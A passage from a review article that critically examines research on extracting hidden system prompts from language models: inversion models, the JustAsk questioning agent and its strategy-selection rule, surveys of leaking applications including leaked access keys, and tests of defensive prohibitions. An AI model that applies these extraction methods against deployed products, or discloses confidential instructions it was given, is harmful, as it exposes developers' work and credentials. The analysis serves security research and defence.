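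Inv2A therefore puts a trained encoder between the answers and the target model. The encoder converts each answer into vectors, and an extra layer adjusts them to the form the target model uses internally. The target model, with its weights unchanged, then decodes these vectors into a prompt. Training first pulls together the encodings of answers to the same prompt and pushes apart those for different prompts, which reduces the effect of random differences between samples. The encoder then learns from known pairs of answers and prompts. To merge several answers, Inv2A joins their encodings end to end, much as output2prompt does.

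Ye and colleagues compared the two methods on Llama-2 Chat 7B, giving both the same number of answers.

| Measure | output2prompt | Inv2A |
|---|---|---|
| User prompts, one answer: BLEU | 35.3 | 41.8 |
| User prompts, one answer: exact | 4.0% | 10.4% |
| System prompts, eight answers: BLEU | 21.3 | 24.3 |
| System prompts, eight answers: cosine | 91.4 | 92.8 |
| System prompts, eight answers: judged similar in effect | 79.2% | 94.2% |
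| System prompts, eight answers: exact | 0% | 0.4% |

The paper's headline gain of 4.77 BLEU points is the average of 6.44 points on user prompts and only 3.09 on hidden system prompts. The 0.4% exact recovery rate amounts to two prompts out of 500. The reduction in training data is more striking. Inv2A needed only 20% to 30% as many examples for comparable performance.

This success may not come from the target model's own latent space. With a different model, Qwen2, as the decoder, BLEU fell only from 35.2 to 33.4. Most of the benefit may come from having a large, capable model write the prompt. If so, the target's weights matter less than the method's design implies. Standard Inv2A needs those weights, which an attacker can get for Qwen or DeepSeek but not for a closed commercial model.

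The target models were also easier to invert than an ordinary service might be. The preprint *An Invariant Latent Space Perspective on Language Model Inversion* (2025) reports first fine-tuning the target on the datasets so that it followed prompts more closely, although some of the other tests used models without this extra training.

### Later attempts at exact recovery

Newer inverters focus on recovering a prompt's exact wording. In *PTP*, Suhail, Naidu and colleagues (2026) trained a model on reversed text so that it predicts the previous token instead of the next one. Given a single answer, the model generates the prompt backwards. They tested it on answers from the small chat model Qwen3-0.6B to 100 user prompts, taken from a set whose prompts were about 25 to 30 tokens long. The inverter scored 64.8 for exact match, against 25.4 for output2prompt, though output2prompt did slightly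 better on cosine similarity (89.4 against 86.1).

The exact-match score of 64.8 is hard to interpret because it is higher than the reported token F1 of 63.6. Token F1 measures shared tokens, and an identical prompt must score 100 on it, so the average F1 cannot be lower than the share of exact matches. The figures Suhail and colleagues give for output2prompt have the same problem, so at least one of the two metrics must follow an unusual definition. However it was calculated, the exact-match score fell to 17 when the answers came from Llama-2, while cosine similarity stayed at 84.

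More access to the model makes exact recovery easier. In *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions*, Nazir, Finlayson and Morris (2025) raised the exact recovery rate from 17% to 60% in one test by using next-token probabilities from several steps of the model's reply. A chat window does not display these probabilities. In *GPT, But Backwards*, Skapars, Manino and colleagues (2025) concluded that no existing method could reliably recover an input from output text or next-token scores alone. Their own search, which also uses the model's internals, recovered natural text of up to 17 tokens.

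None of these experiments inverted the answers of a leading 2026 model, and none came close to the length of a large commercial prompt.

### A working copy without the original words

*Do System Prompts Leave Behavioral Fingerprints?* (2026) defines two prompts as functionally equivalent if they elicit comparable behaviour on tasks. To detect clones, it checks whether the average embedding of a suspect's answers is closer to that of the original's answers than to that of answers from an unrelated prompt in the same field.

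The output2prompt researchers had GPT-4o compare the two texts, which is weaker evidence than running both prompts. GPT-4o's judgments were also unstable. Further training on role descriptions from Awesome-ChatGPT-Prompts raised cosine similarity from 83.9 to 92.0 but lowered GPT-4o's approval rate from 77.2% to 54.5%. The researchers attribute the drop to noise, since GPT-4o often rejected very similar prompts.

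Their examples show where a copy might go wrong. A prompt for GitHub Copilot, a programming assistant, restricts it to software development, gives it a stock reminder for other questions, and tells it to plan in pseudocode before putting its code in a single block. The reconstruction correctly describes an assistant that explains code, generates tests and answers questions about the VS Code editor, but it leaves out all of those rules. A clone built from it would probably seem right when asked for a unit test, but would probably also answer a request for a recipe instead of giving the reminder. Another prompt, for a web-development assistant, forbids it to admit that it doesn't know something. The reconstruction omits this too, so the copy might admit it.

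Suhail and colleagues tested their reconstructions by feeding each one back to the model and comparing the new answer with the original. The new answers shared much more wording with the originals than answers from output2prompt's reconstructions did (a BLEU score of 64.9 against 33.6). This is a more direct test of function, but it used short requests, where one answer draws on most of the prompt.

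Similarity of text and similarity of behaviour can also improve at very different rates. ExtraHerO, an attack by Li and colleagues, reconstructs a prompt section by section, using extraction queries instead of ordinary questions. On a GPT-4o chatbot, it improved on earlier attacks by an average of 12.5% in similarity to the true prompt and 2.3% in similarity of behaviour. On agents that operate a screen for the user, the gains were 12.2% in text and 34.3% in behaviour.

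### How much the answers can reveal

Information theory puts an upper limit on what any inverter can learn, however well someone trains it. Let P be the hidden prompt, which counts as random because the attacker doesn't know it, and let R_1 to R_k be the responses to k questions chosen in advance. The entropy H(P) measures the attacker's initial uncertainty in bits. If 16 prompts are equally likely, for example, H(P) is 4 bits. The mutual information

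I(P; R_i) = H(P) − H(P | R_i)

is the average amount by which response R_i reduces that uncertainty, where H(P | R_i) is the uncertainty that remains after the attacker has read it. *Bits Leaked per Query* (2025) uses mutual information in the same way, to count the bits that one query discloses about whatever the attacker wants to know.

Now assume that the responses are independent given P. This means that, once the prompt is fixed, no answer influences another, as is normally true of separate sessions. Then two limits hold:

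I(P; R_1, …, R_k) ≤ I(P; R_1) + … + I(P; R_k)

I(P; R_1, …, R_k) ≤ H(P)

We can derive the sum by writing the information from all the responses as H(R_1, …, R_k) − H(R_1, …, R_k | P). The joint entropy H(R_1, …, R_k) is at most the sum of the separate entropies H(R_i), because any overlap between answers makes them jointly more predictable. The independence assumption makes the conditional entropy H(R_1, …, R_k | P) equal to the sum of the terms H(R_i | P). Subtracting the second sum from the first gives the limit. The other inequality holds because the attacker's remaining uncertainty can't fall below zero.

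Suppose the only unknown is whether a prompt asks for a formal or a casual tone. Both are equally likely, and each answer sounds like the requested tone 80% of the time. One answer provides 0.28 bits of information about the tone. Three answers would provide 0.83 bits if they didn't overlap, but they provide 0.59 because they partly repeat one another. Adding the information from ten answers separately gives 2.8 bits, although there is only one bit to learn. This kind of overlap would explain why output2prompt stopped improving after 64 answers, but a small inverter might also have been unable to use the extra evidence.

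The same reasoning gives a minimum number of queries. *Multi-Stage Prompt Inference Attacks on Enterprise LLM Systems* (2025) derives T ≥ H(S)/ℓ, where T is the number of queries, H(S) is the entropy of the secret S in bits, and ℓ is the average number of bits each response leaks. A 40-bit secret that leaks half a bit per response therefore needs at least 80 queries. If a random access key has no effect on ordinary answers, no number of ordinary questions will recover it, although a direct request might.

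The independence assumption matters because two answers from the same conversation can reveal more together than they do separately. For example, a model with a secret bit b might first output a random bit r and then indicate only whether b and r are equal. Neither answer alone reveals anything about b, but together they determine it. In the system-prompt experiment with output2prompt, GPT-3.5 produced each batch of 16 items in one conversation, so the limit applies only if each conversation counts as a single response, which gives four responses instead of 64.

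If no question triggers an instruction, the answers contain no direct evidence of it. *Extracting Prompts by Inverting LLM Outputs* gives the example of a prompt for a historical analyst who turns into a futuristic technologist whenever the user enters "CHANGE". An attacker who never enters that word recovers only the historian part of the prompt. There may still be indirect evidence, because instructions tend to occur together. An attacker who has identified a travel assistant can guess that its prompt mentions refunds, but the guess relies on general knowledge of travel assistants and may get the actual rule backwards.

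The limit also explains why exact wording is harder to recover than meaning. "Keep answers under 80 words" and "Never use more than 79 words" mean the same thing. If the model treats them identically, no number of answers will show which one the developer wrote. Ye and colleagues likewise say their method is limited in cases where several prompts lead to the same output.

### From 200 tokens to thousands of words

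The output2prompt researchers conclude that many prompts are "intrinsically vulnerable to extraction". This must be true in a weak sense, because any useful prompt changes the answers and so leaves some evidence in them. (The same is true of a prompt stored as vectors, though it has no wording to copy.) But that evidence may not be enough to recover most of a written prompt's text.

Even on short prompts, the evidence is more mixed than the paper's discussion suggests. The researchers write that output2prompt succeeds more than 75% of the time on new sets of prompts, as judged by GPT-4o. But only two of the eight results they report, which cover four sets before and after further training, exceed 75%. On ShareGPT, the success rate was 43.8% without further training and 39.5% with it.

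They also tested longer prompts, up to an average of 433 tokens. The inverter had learned to write about 200 tokens, and its reconstructions still averaged 204. BLEU dropped from 36.7 at the usual length to 14.0, but cosine similarity only fell from 97.8 to 97.4. The researchers take this as a sign that the reconstructions keep the essence of a long prompt. That seems fair for these prompts, because GPT-3.5 had mostly lengthened them by elaborating on the same short description. Losing the second half of a prompt would matter much more if it contained 20 new rules, and these results don't show that cosine similarity would detect the loss.

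Production prompts are far longer. In Patsakis and colleagues' collection, even the narrow assistants built into other products averaged 1,368 words, and the five leaked Claude prompts they matched with official versions ran from 14,190 to 24,784 words. The system-prompt version of output2prompt has a limit of 256 tokens, or roughly 190 words. That is about 3% of the average chat assistant's prompt and about 1% of a leaked Claude prompt, so at best it could produce a summary. A developer could raise the limit but would need thousands of long prompts with known text for training, and synthetic ones would bring back the problem of predictable templates.

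Besides length, another obstacle is that much of the tool and protocol text that fills these prompts probably affects an answer only when the model uses the tool in question. Asking the model to describe itself might reveal that it has a search tool, but probably not the format of the tool's parameters.

Li and colleagues saw recovery drop when they hid the model's reasoning and tool calls, which also fits information theory. If R is the raw response and f is the processing the application does before showing it, then I(P; f(R)) ≤ I(P; R), because processing a response can't add information about the prompt P. When an agent shows only a click on a button, many different prompts could have led to that click.

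## An automated agent that questioned 41 commercial models

*Just Ask* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, January 2026) describes JustAsk, a coding agent, or language model that can write and run programs. Unlike an inverter, it needs no training prompts. It questions another model, tries a different approach when one fails, and stops when the answers it gets are similar enough to each other. The researchers reported success on all 41 commercial models they tried.

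The researchers had no true prompt to compare with for most of those models. The 100% therefore means that JustAsk got similar answers from every model, not that those answers necessarily describe a hidden prompt.

### How the agent picks its next question

JustAsk has 28 questioning strategies. Half of them use a single message and half spread the request over several turns of one conversation. Some alter the form of the request, while others use the kind of persuasion that works on people. To choose among them, the agent uses a rule called Upper Confidence Bound, a standard answer to the problem of a gambler facing slot machines with unknown payouts:

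UCB(s) = r̄_s + c √(ln N / n_s)

Here r̄_s is the success rate of strategy s, n_s is the number of times the agent has tried it, N is the total number of attempts across all strategies, and c is a constant. The agent picks the strategy with the highest total. The first term favours strategies that have worked so far, and the second adds a bonus for those the agent has rarely tried, because one failure may just be bad luck.

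In an example with c = 1, the agent has made ten attempts. Strategy A succeeded in three of six, so it scores 0.5 + 0.62 = 1.12. Strategy B failed in its only attempt, so its score is just its bonus of 1.52. The other three attempts went to a strategy that never worked. B has the highest score, so the agent tries it next. If B fails again, its score drops to 1.09 and A's rises to 1.13, so the agent goes back to A.

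In the procedure printed in the paper, success rates could never influence the choice of strategy on a single target. The procedure starts each model with empty counts and stops at the first success. An untried strategy has an infinite bonus, so the agent would try all 28 before repeating one, but its budget was only 20 attempts per model. Anything JustAsk learned must have come from records carried over from other models or from the coding agent's own judgement. The project's website, *System Prompt Open* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026), does mention rules and statistics that develop through interaction.

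The researchers tested the rule on Claude Sonnet 4, using a prompt they knew. The scores are cosine similarities between the best answer and the true prompt.

| Method | 3 attempts | 5 attempts | 10 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request, no strategies | 0.801 | 0.800 | 0.801 |
| Strategies chosen at random | 0.713 | 0.757 | 0.867 |
| Strategies chosen by the rule | 0.756 | 0.867 | 0.889 |

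With three attempts, the plain request did best. With ten, random choice did nearly as well as the rule, so the rule mainly reduced the number of attempts needed. Like Zhang and Ippolito's early success rates, these scores apply only if someone can recognise the best answer.

JustAsk did not clearly beat Raccoon, a fixed list of hand-written extraction queries from 2024. When each method had three attempts at a known prompt of 1,168 tokens, Raccoon scored higher on DeepSeek V3 (0.950 against 0.752) and Gemini Flash (0.941 against 0.812). The two were level on Claude Sonnet 4, and JustAsk scored higher on GPT-4o (0.727 against 0.701). The inverter output2prompt, which writes only short prompts, scored between 0.36 and 0.67 on the same prompt. JustAsk's results did vary less from one target to another, as *Just Ask* stresses.

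### What counted as success

JustAsk checks whether answers are consistent with each other because it has no original prompt to compare them with. It measures the cosine similarity between the embeddings of two answers to the same strategy, then does the same for answers to different strategies. The consistency score is the average of the two similarities, and a score of 0.7 or more counts as a successful extraction.

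The researchers say they set the threshold after examining scores from successful and failed attempts. All 41 models pass at 0.7, but not all would pass if the threshold were much higher.

| Consistency required | Models that pass |
|---|---|
| 0.70 | 41 (100%) |
| 0.75 | 37 (90.2%) |
| 0.80 | 30 (73.2%) |
| 0.85 | 19 (46.3%) |

Five models also passed only because the two scores were averaged. They scored below 0.7 on the comparison between different strategies but higher on the comparison between repeated requests. Agreement between repeated requests is weaker evidence, since a model tends to answer the same request in the same way whether or not the answer is true. Requiring 0.7 across different strategies would have left 36 successes.

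The records are also inconsistent. The table of full results lists both scores for every model, but according to its caption the researchers recorded the same-strategy score for only two models and the cross-strategy score for 32. The log for MiniMax M2.1 contains a single attempt and a note that no further validation was needed, yet the table lists two consistency scores for that model, each of which requires at least two answers. These could be mistakes in preparing the paper, perhaps a caption left over from an earlier draft. They matter more than usual because, for most of the models, the scores are the only evidence that anything was recovered.

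The researchers also graded what they had recovered, and most of the grades were low despite the high success rate. They classed the extraction from one model (2%) as verbatim, those from 12 models (29%) as strong semantic recovery, with specific rules and priorities, and those from 28 models (68%) as weak semantic recovery, meaning a basic identity and generic guidelines about being helpful and harmless. The verbatim extraction came from Grok 4.1 Fast, made by Elon Musk's company xAI.

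Those grades are hard to reconcile with the abstract, which claims "full or near-complete system prompt recovery". A text that names a model and says it tries to be helpful, honest and safe would fit nearly any assistant on the market, and anyone could write it without questioning the model. By the researchers' own grading, 13 of the 41 extractions contained something more specific. Promptfoo, which makes testing tools for AI applications, nonetheless repeats the 100% figure in its vulnerability catalogue. The lay summary that accompanies *Just Ask* at the machine-learning conference ICML makes the slightly weaker claim that JustAsk succeeded "nearly every time".

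### Whether there was a prompt to find

Most of the 41 targets were bare models rather than finished products. The researchers reached them through OpenRouter, a service that forwards requests from programs to models from many vendors. If the user supplies no system prompt, a model reached this way may have no hidden instructions unless the vendor or the host adds some.

Grok evidently had a system prompt. It returned a block of policy text, including markup tags, that resembled a prompt xAI had published. For many of the other models, the evidence is compatible with an empty prompt. Claude Opus 4.5 described its identity and principles but denied having a document that it could quote. The researchers logged this as a partial success and a later five-turn conversation as a full one. The denial may have been a disguised refusal, but it may also have been correct.

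After 11 turns, GPT-5.2-Codex produced a complete template of operating instructions, which it presented as a fictional example. The researchers treat the fictional framing as a disguise and say that the template mirrors the structure of the actual prompt, but they had no actual prompt to compare it with. A capable model can write a plausible system prompt for a coding assistant on request, so the template alone is poor evidence of what the model's system prompt contained, or whether it had one.

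For 33 of the 41 models, the agent needed nothing more elaborate than asking the model to reflect on itself. But vendors train their models to decline certain requests and to describe themselves in certain terms, and these behaviours remain when the system prompt is empty. A model can therefore give a stable account of its "guidelines" without having a system prompt. The researchers suggest that paraphrases were so common because models learn to describe their behaviour instead of quoting their instructions, but paraphrases would also be common if the models had no instructions to quote.

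This should be easy to test for the 23 models that the paper classes as open-weight, since anyone can download them. Someone could run each model with an empty system prompt, ask the same questions and compare the answers with the supposed extractions. If they matched, the extractions would describe the model's training.

### Comparisons with real prompts

JustAsk recovered a good deal of the real prompts that were available for comparison. Its Grok extraction had a similarity of 0.89 to the published text, and its extraction from a subagent of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, reached 0.94. (A subagent has its own prompt and handles part of the main agent's job.) The matching details are better evidence than the scores, since prompts for competing products can be just as similar. JustAsk found Grok's tag structure and the name of its paid subscription. From Claude Code it recovered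 a ban on creating, changing or deleting files, and a four-step planning procedure that also appears in text others had taken from the program's installation package.

In March 2026, a file in that package exposed Claude Code's source code, which allowed a further check. The researchers compared the source with their extractions from January and put the accuracy at 85% to 95%. *System Prompt Open* also lists the errors. The best extraction missed one forbidden command. Another added short reasons that were not in the source, and a third lost an instruction about completeness. The worst missed two entire sections and about 40% of the detailed rules on code style, so it is unclear what the 85% measures.

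All five Claude Code extractions had consistency scores of 0.90 or more, so the scores did not show that one of them lacked two sections.

Two more products, Google's Gemini CLI and OpenAI's Codex CLI, are open-source programming assistants whose prompts anyone can read in the code. The similarities were 0.872 for Gemini CLI and 0.671 for Codex CLI. These are probably the study's most useful results for judging the risk to a real application, because the researchers could check them against a prompt that certainly existed. They support the claim that an automated questioner can recover much of the meaning of a product's prompt, though how much it recovers depends on the product.

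The paper also argues that the extracted prompts are genuine because they follow the structure that other research describes for production prompts. It says that 91% of the 46 extracted prompts (41 models and five Claude Code agents) contain explicit priority statements. But a model that was making up a prompt would presumably copy the usual structure too. The figure also conflicts with the table of full results, which lists a priority hierarchy for only 12 of the 41 models. Even if all five Claude Code prompts had one, the total would be 17 out of 46, or 37%.

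### When agreement is evidence

How strongly a match suggests that answers are real depends on how often false answers also match. Suppose two answers match 95% of the time when the model draws on a real prompt, and 5% of the time when it makes up a new answer each time. A match then multiplies the odds that the answers are real by 19. But if the model habitually repeats a false answer, so that false answers match 90% of the time, a match multiplies the odds by only 0.95/0.90, or about 1.06. Further matches add little evidence, because the same habit produces them all.

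Language models do have habits like this, and naming the wrong maker is one of the best documented. *I'm Spartacus, No, I'm Spartacus* (2024), a study of "identity confusion", collects earlier cases. When a user asked Google's Bard in Chinese whether Baidu had developed it, Bard answered yes and then denied that Google had. Spark, a model from the Chinese company iFlytek, appeared to acknowledge OpenAI as its developer. One explanation is that models learn from text written by other models, including passages in which those models introduce themselves.

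In the JustAsk experiment, 11 of the 41 models named the wrong developer at least once, most often OpenAI. Six never named the right one, however the agent asked, and two gave both right and wrong answers. The other three corrected themselves when the researchers pointed out whose interface they were using, though a model that tends to agree with its user might have changed its answer anyway.

All 11 count among the 41 successes. In the six persistent cases, the extraction names the wrong developer, a basic error that the consistency check did not catch. The rest of the extraction could still be accurate, but the wrong name more likely came from training data than from a vendor's prompt, and the general principles around it may well have come from training data too.

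The check can also pass answers that contradict each other. Step3, a model from the company StepFun, named StepFun, DeepSeek or OpenAI as its maker depending on the strategy. Step3 still had a cross-strategy score of 0.689 and an overall score of 0.770.

Agreement was stronger evidence in the work of Zhang and colleagues because they had measured how often their estimator was wrong and knew that the services they tested had prompts. JustAsk applied a fixed threshold, whose error rate had not been measured, to models that may not have had prompts.

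### A correlation from four models

The researchers directly tested whether consistency indicates accuracy. They gave known prompts to GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4.1 Fast, attacked the models, and found a correlation of 0.94 between consistency and similarity to the true prompt. *Just Ask* concludes that a high score reliably indicates an accurate extraction.

That correlation is based on 12 pairs of scores. If the pairs were independent, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 0.79 to 0.98, which is still a strong relationship. But the pairs come from only four models, and results from the same model tend to be similar, so the real uncertainty is larger.

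A correlation between consistency and similarity to the truth also doesn't show that the two scores are close. If similarity were always 0.3 below consistency, the correlation would be 1, but bad extractions would still pass the threshold. In one of the 12 pairs, consistency was 0.70, just enough to count as a success, but similarity to the truth was only 0.58.

A bigger problem is that the researchers built each "known" prompt from the identity and guidelines that JustAsk had already extracted from the same model. Grok, for example, received a prompt based on Grok's earlier account of itself. A model that ignored its prompt and described itself as it had the first time would give answers that agreed with each other and resembled the "hidden" text, even though nothing had leaked. The test therefore can't distinguish a model that reveals its prompt from one that repeats its usual description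 of itself, and the 41-model result depends on that distinction.

A better test would use prompts full of arbitrary rules that no model would guess, such as an unusual name or a ban on some harmless subject. The tests on the two open-source programming assistants come closer to this, and their scores of 0.872 and 0.671 are better evidence for JustAsk than the correlation is.

### Telling the model to keep quiet

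The researchers also tested defences on the same four models and prompts. They compared no protection, one sentence asking the model not to share its configuration, and a detailed instruction of about 2,500 characters that listed the known types of attack and supplied a standard refusal. The table shows how similar the extracted text was to the prompt, so lower values mean better protection.

| Model | No instruction | Simple instruction | Detailed instruction |
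|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.600 | 0.616 | 0.507 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.783 | 0.754 | 0.612 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.702 | 0.652 | 0.578 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0.790 | 0.682 | 0.651 |
| Average | 0.719 | 0.676 | 0.587 |

The simple instruction reduced the average score by 6%, although the score for Opus 4.5 rose slightly. The detailed instruction reduced the average by 18.4% and lowered the score for all four models. A developer who relies on one polite sentence seems to get very little protection from it.

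The researchers argue that, because every score stayed above 0.5, attackers can still extract substantial information whatever the prompt says. They also call the 18.4% a practical upper limit for defences written into the prompt, although they tried only one detailed version. Testing the first claim would require each model's score with no system prompt, which the three conditions don't include. That score could be well above zero, because the prompts started out as the models' own self-descriptions. If it were around 0.5, then Opus 4.5 would have leaked almost nothing with the detailed instruction, where it scored 0.507.

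## A survey of 1,200 deployed applications

JustAsk mostly questioned bare models, some of which may have had no system prompt to disclose. Yang and colleagues tested finished applications, whose developers had written instructions for them. They chose 200 from each of six platforms: OpenAI's GPT Store, Quora's Poe, ByteDance's Coze, Alibaba's Tongyi Agent Platform, Baidu AgentBuilder and Tencent Yuanqi. The applications varied in popularity, function and category.

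Of the 1,200 applications, 1,064 (88.7%) leaked. Leakage rates ranged from 81.0% on the most resistant platform to 93.5% on the least. If the samples are effectively random, each platform's rate has a margin of error of roughly three to five points, so the difference between the highest and lowest rates is probably real. The researchers anonymised the platforms, so readers can't link that difference to a particular model or policy.

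### What counted as a leak

The extraction queries came from open-source security communities. An automated script sent each one to an application ten times and cleared the chat history after each query session. The paper doesn't give the number of queries.

The researchers verified suspected leaks in two ways. If a developer had published contact details, the researchers asked whether the output matched the system prompt. Otherwise, they checked whether the suspected text appeared, with consistent meaning, in at least seven of the ten answers to the same query. Two researchers then reviewed the logs separately, and the case counted only if both judged it a leak.

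The paper doesn't report how many leaks were verified by each method. The researchers contacted 368 developers, so if each had one application in the sample, developers confirmed at most 35% of the leaks. Verification of the other 696 or more would depend on repetition and the reviewers' judgement.

To see how strict the seven-in-ten rule is, suppose that some content appears in each answer with probability p, independently of the other answers. The chance that it passes is

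P(X ≥ 7) = Σ_k=7..10 C(10, k) p^k (1 − p)^(10−k)

where X is the number of answers that contain it and C(10, k) is the number of ways to choose k answers out of ten.

| Chance of appearing in one answer | Chance of passing the rule |
|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.1% |
| 0.3 | 1% |
| 0.5 | 17% |
| 0.7 | 65% |
| 0.8 | 88% |
| 0.9 | 99% |

The rule is good at rejecting content that appears by chance, but it also rejects many real leaks. A prompt that appears in three answers out of ten would almost always fail on any one query, although an outsider could probably extract it within a few tries. In this respect the survey underestimates the risk. Using many queries makes the rule more lenient. With 50 queries, content that appears in 30% of the answers to each has a 41% chance of passing at least once, whether it is real or invented.

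Like JustAsk's consistency check, the rule does not screen out made-up text that the model repeats. *Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) documents models giving the same wrong answer across random samples, and reports that such errors stay as common or become more common as models get larger. A second reviewer is only a partial safeguard, since both reviewers read the same answers and neither has the true prompt.

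Repeated invention is less of a concern here than for JustAsk, because these applications presumably had instructions to leak. A model is also very unlikely to invent some details twice. If an arbitrary access key appears in seven separate answers, it almost certainly came from the prompt. Repeated statements that a travel assistant should be friendly are weaker evidence, because they could easily have come from the model's training.

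### What leaked, and how the vendors responded

Every leak contained task logic, the instructions that define the application's job and rules. Other kinds of content were much rarer. The counts below are approximate because the paper gives only percentages.

| Content | Share of leaking applications | Approximate number | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task logic | 100% | 1,064 | Role, task and operating rules |
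| Workflow details | 5.1% | 54 | Workflow names, tool-calling patterns, parameters |
| Knowledge-base content | 4.7% | 50 | Private documents |
| Developers' personal data | 2.9% | 31 | Names, phone numbers, home addresses |
| Access secrets | 1.6% | 17 | Keys and private addresses for outside services |
| Internal defence rules | 0.8% | 9 | Rules for resisting attacks on the underlying model |

Yang and colleagues say that the task logic would let an attacker clone an application, but they don't report building any clones. Another survey found a little evidence of copying. In *Privacy and Security Threat for OpenAI GPTs*, Wei, Zhao and colleagues (2025) extracted instructions from custom GPTs, the assistants that people build and publish in OpenAI's store. Among 10,000 of these GPTs, they found two pairs that had identical instructions but different builders.

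Leaked credentials do the most immediate damage. One popular travel planner had a key for the mapping service Amap in its prompt (a design fault in itself), so anyone who extracted the prompt could have used the developer's account. The developer cancelled the key after hearing from the researchers.

All six platforms acknowledged the researchers' reports. Alibaba and Baidu classed the leaks as medium-severity vulnerabilities and gave bounty acknowledgements. The other four recognised the risk without assigning a severity. OpenAI states in its public policy that "model safety issues do not fit well within a bug bounty program" because they are not separate bugs that someone can fix directly. Many of the developers who replied were surprised that users could obtain their prompts, and some removed personal information or revoked credentials. When the researchers wrote the paper, they were still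 waiting to hear what the platforms would do.

### Why "do not reveal this" often fails

About 52% of the leaking applications (roughly 553) had instructions that forbade disclosure. This figure alone doesn't show how well such instructions work, because the researchers couldn't read the prompts of the 136 applications that didn't leak. If those prompts were much more likely to contain a prohibition, prohibitions may have helped.

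The counts limit how much the prohibitions could have helped. Even if all 136 applications that did not leak had a prohibition, 553 of 689 protected applications would have leaked. The true leak rate for protected applications is therefore at least about 80%, assuming the researchers classified the leaks and prohibitions correctly.

An experiment with a planted secret produced similar results without relying on consistency. In *Eight in Ten LLMs Leak System-Prompt Secrets*, Zoppi Serpa, Rocha and Pedrini (2026) gave 363 models a system prompt containing a random 16-character code and an instruction never to reveal it in any form, including translation, riddles and games. An AI agent, guided by a human researcher, then tried to persuade each model to reveal the code, and succeeded with 296 (82%). The researchers discarded another 17 models. The remaining 50 were still pending, so they haven't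 been shown to be resistant. Of the 300 successes, which include four models released later, 170 involved switching to a language other than English.

Success in this experiment required an exact match with the random code, so an invented answer could not count. But a single disclosure was enough, which is much less demanding than seven in ten. The researchers caution that one success doesn't show that a model would leak consistently. They tested models that had been given a short artificial prompt, rather than deployed products.

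Other results are more favourable to written prohibitions. Wu, Wu and Zheng (2025), in *An Empirical Study on the Security Vulnerabilities of GPTs*, extracted prompts from over 80% of the most popular custom GPTs they attacked, then rebuilt some of them with added protective wording. They repeated their attacks on the rebuilt versions and concluded that the wording was an effective safeguard. But because the attacks hadn't changed, the result doesn't show how well the wording would work against someone who adapts to it. *Assessing Prompt Injection Risks in 200+ Custom GPTs* (2023) had already raised this concern after a test that gave each expert only ten queries.

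The wording of a prohibition also matters. Wei and colleagues found that basic queries defeated 77.5% of the custom GPTs with defensive instructions. Short confidentiality statements were the weakest. Longer defences held up better, especially those that included examples of attacks and specified the exact refusal to give.

### Attention drift

A prohibition on revealing the system prompt can fail because the model receives it as text, in the same stream as the user's message. Zoppi Serpa and colleagues point out that models learn during training to rank a developer's instructions above a user's, but their architecture doesn't enforce this ranking. The answer therefore depends on how strongly the prohibition and the extraction query each influence the model.

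Yang and colleagues tried to observe this competition inside the model. Before writing a token, a language model assigns a weight, called attention, to every earlier token in its input. It compares a vector q, which represents its current state, with a vector k_i for each earlier token:

z_i = q · k_i / √d,  a_i = exp(z_i) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

The score z_i is higher when the two vectors point in similar directions, and d is the number of entries in each vector. The second formula, softmax, turns the scores into token probabilities, with the temperature set to 1.

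The researchers then measured how these weights divided between the prohibition and the extraction query. They called the result the defence attention ratio:

DAR = A_def / (A_def + A_adv)

A_def is the average attention on a token of the prohibition, and A_adv is the average on a token of the query. If these are 0.001 and 0.004, the ratio A_def / (A_def + A_adv) is 0.2. A ratio of 0.5 means the prohibition and the query receive equal attention per token.

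The researchers combined ten prompts from LeakBench, their own test collection, with 100 prohibitions and 200 extraction queries, giving 200,000 trials for each of three small open models. They used GPT-4.1 to sort the outcomes, then compared trials in which the model clearly revealed its prompt with trials in which it clearly refused. In all three models, the ratio tended to be lower when the attack succeeded. They call this pattern attention drift, although the difference was already present at the first token of the answer.

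They traced the imbalance through the calculation. The model's internal representations of the two texts showed almost no difference in magnitude. The vectors k_i showed a small one in favour of the query. A clear gap appeared in the scores z_i, and softmax widened it. Most scores were negative and contributed little after the exponential, so the researchers concentrated on tokens with scores of zero or more. Their approximation for the ratio of attention on a query token to attention on a prohibition token, after adjusting for the number of tokens in each text, is

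R ≈ (ρ_A / ρ_D) × exp(μ_A − μ_D)

ρ is the share of a text's tokens with non-negative scores, μ is the average of those scores, and the subscripts A and D stand for the query and the prohibition. The paper gives these values for successful attacks, and the last column below shows the result of applying the formula to them.

| Model | ρ: query, prohibition | μ: query, prohibition | R |
|---|---|---|---|
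| Llama-2-7B | 1.54%, 1.39% | 0.335, 0.242 | 1.22 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3.58%, 3.31% | 0.727, 0.631 | 1.19 |
| Mistral-7B | 8.71%, 5.84% | 0.616, 0.523 | 1.64 |

On these averages, a query token gets only about 1.2 times as much attention as a prohibition token in the two Llama models. That difference is too small to explain the paper's example of a successful attack, in which the prohibition received almost no attention. A few tokens with very high scores could make the real imbalance much larger, since averages hide them and softmax magnifies them. But the paper's explanation, that softmax amplifies small average advantages, explains little of the effect by itself. The paper also gives no matching values for failed attacks, so readers can't tell from the table whether the same advantage was present when the model refused.

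In the experiment, disclosure correlated with low attention to the prohibition. Yang and colleagues go further and call attention drift a root cause. The low attention could instead be a symptom, if a model that is already going to comply concentrates on the request. The wording of some queries might also cause both the low attention and the disclosure. A better test would change the attention weights directly, without changing the text, and see whether the model still disclosed its prompt.

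The closest thing to such a test is an experiment on AREA, the paper's own defence, which adds learned vectors after the prohibition and trains them partly to attract attention to it. When the researchers left out the attention part of the training, protection weakened on the one model they tested. This supports a causal role for attention, but protection weakened more when they left out the part that trained the model to refuse. All of this evidence comes from open models, which may behave differently from those behind the surveyed applications.

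### The 14,904 custom GPTs

*A Large-Scale Empirical Analysis of Custom GPTs' Vulnerabilities in the OpenAI Ecosystem* (Ogundoyin, Ikram and colleagues, 2025), an earlier survey, is often cited for the claim that 92.2% of 14,904 custom GPTs leak their prompts. Zoppi Serpa and colleagues, for example, repeat it. Neither number is quite right. The abstract gives 92.20%, but the body and conclusion give 92.90%, which the results for each category support.

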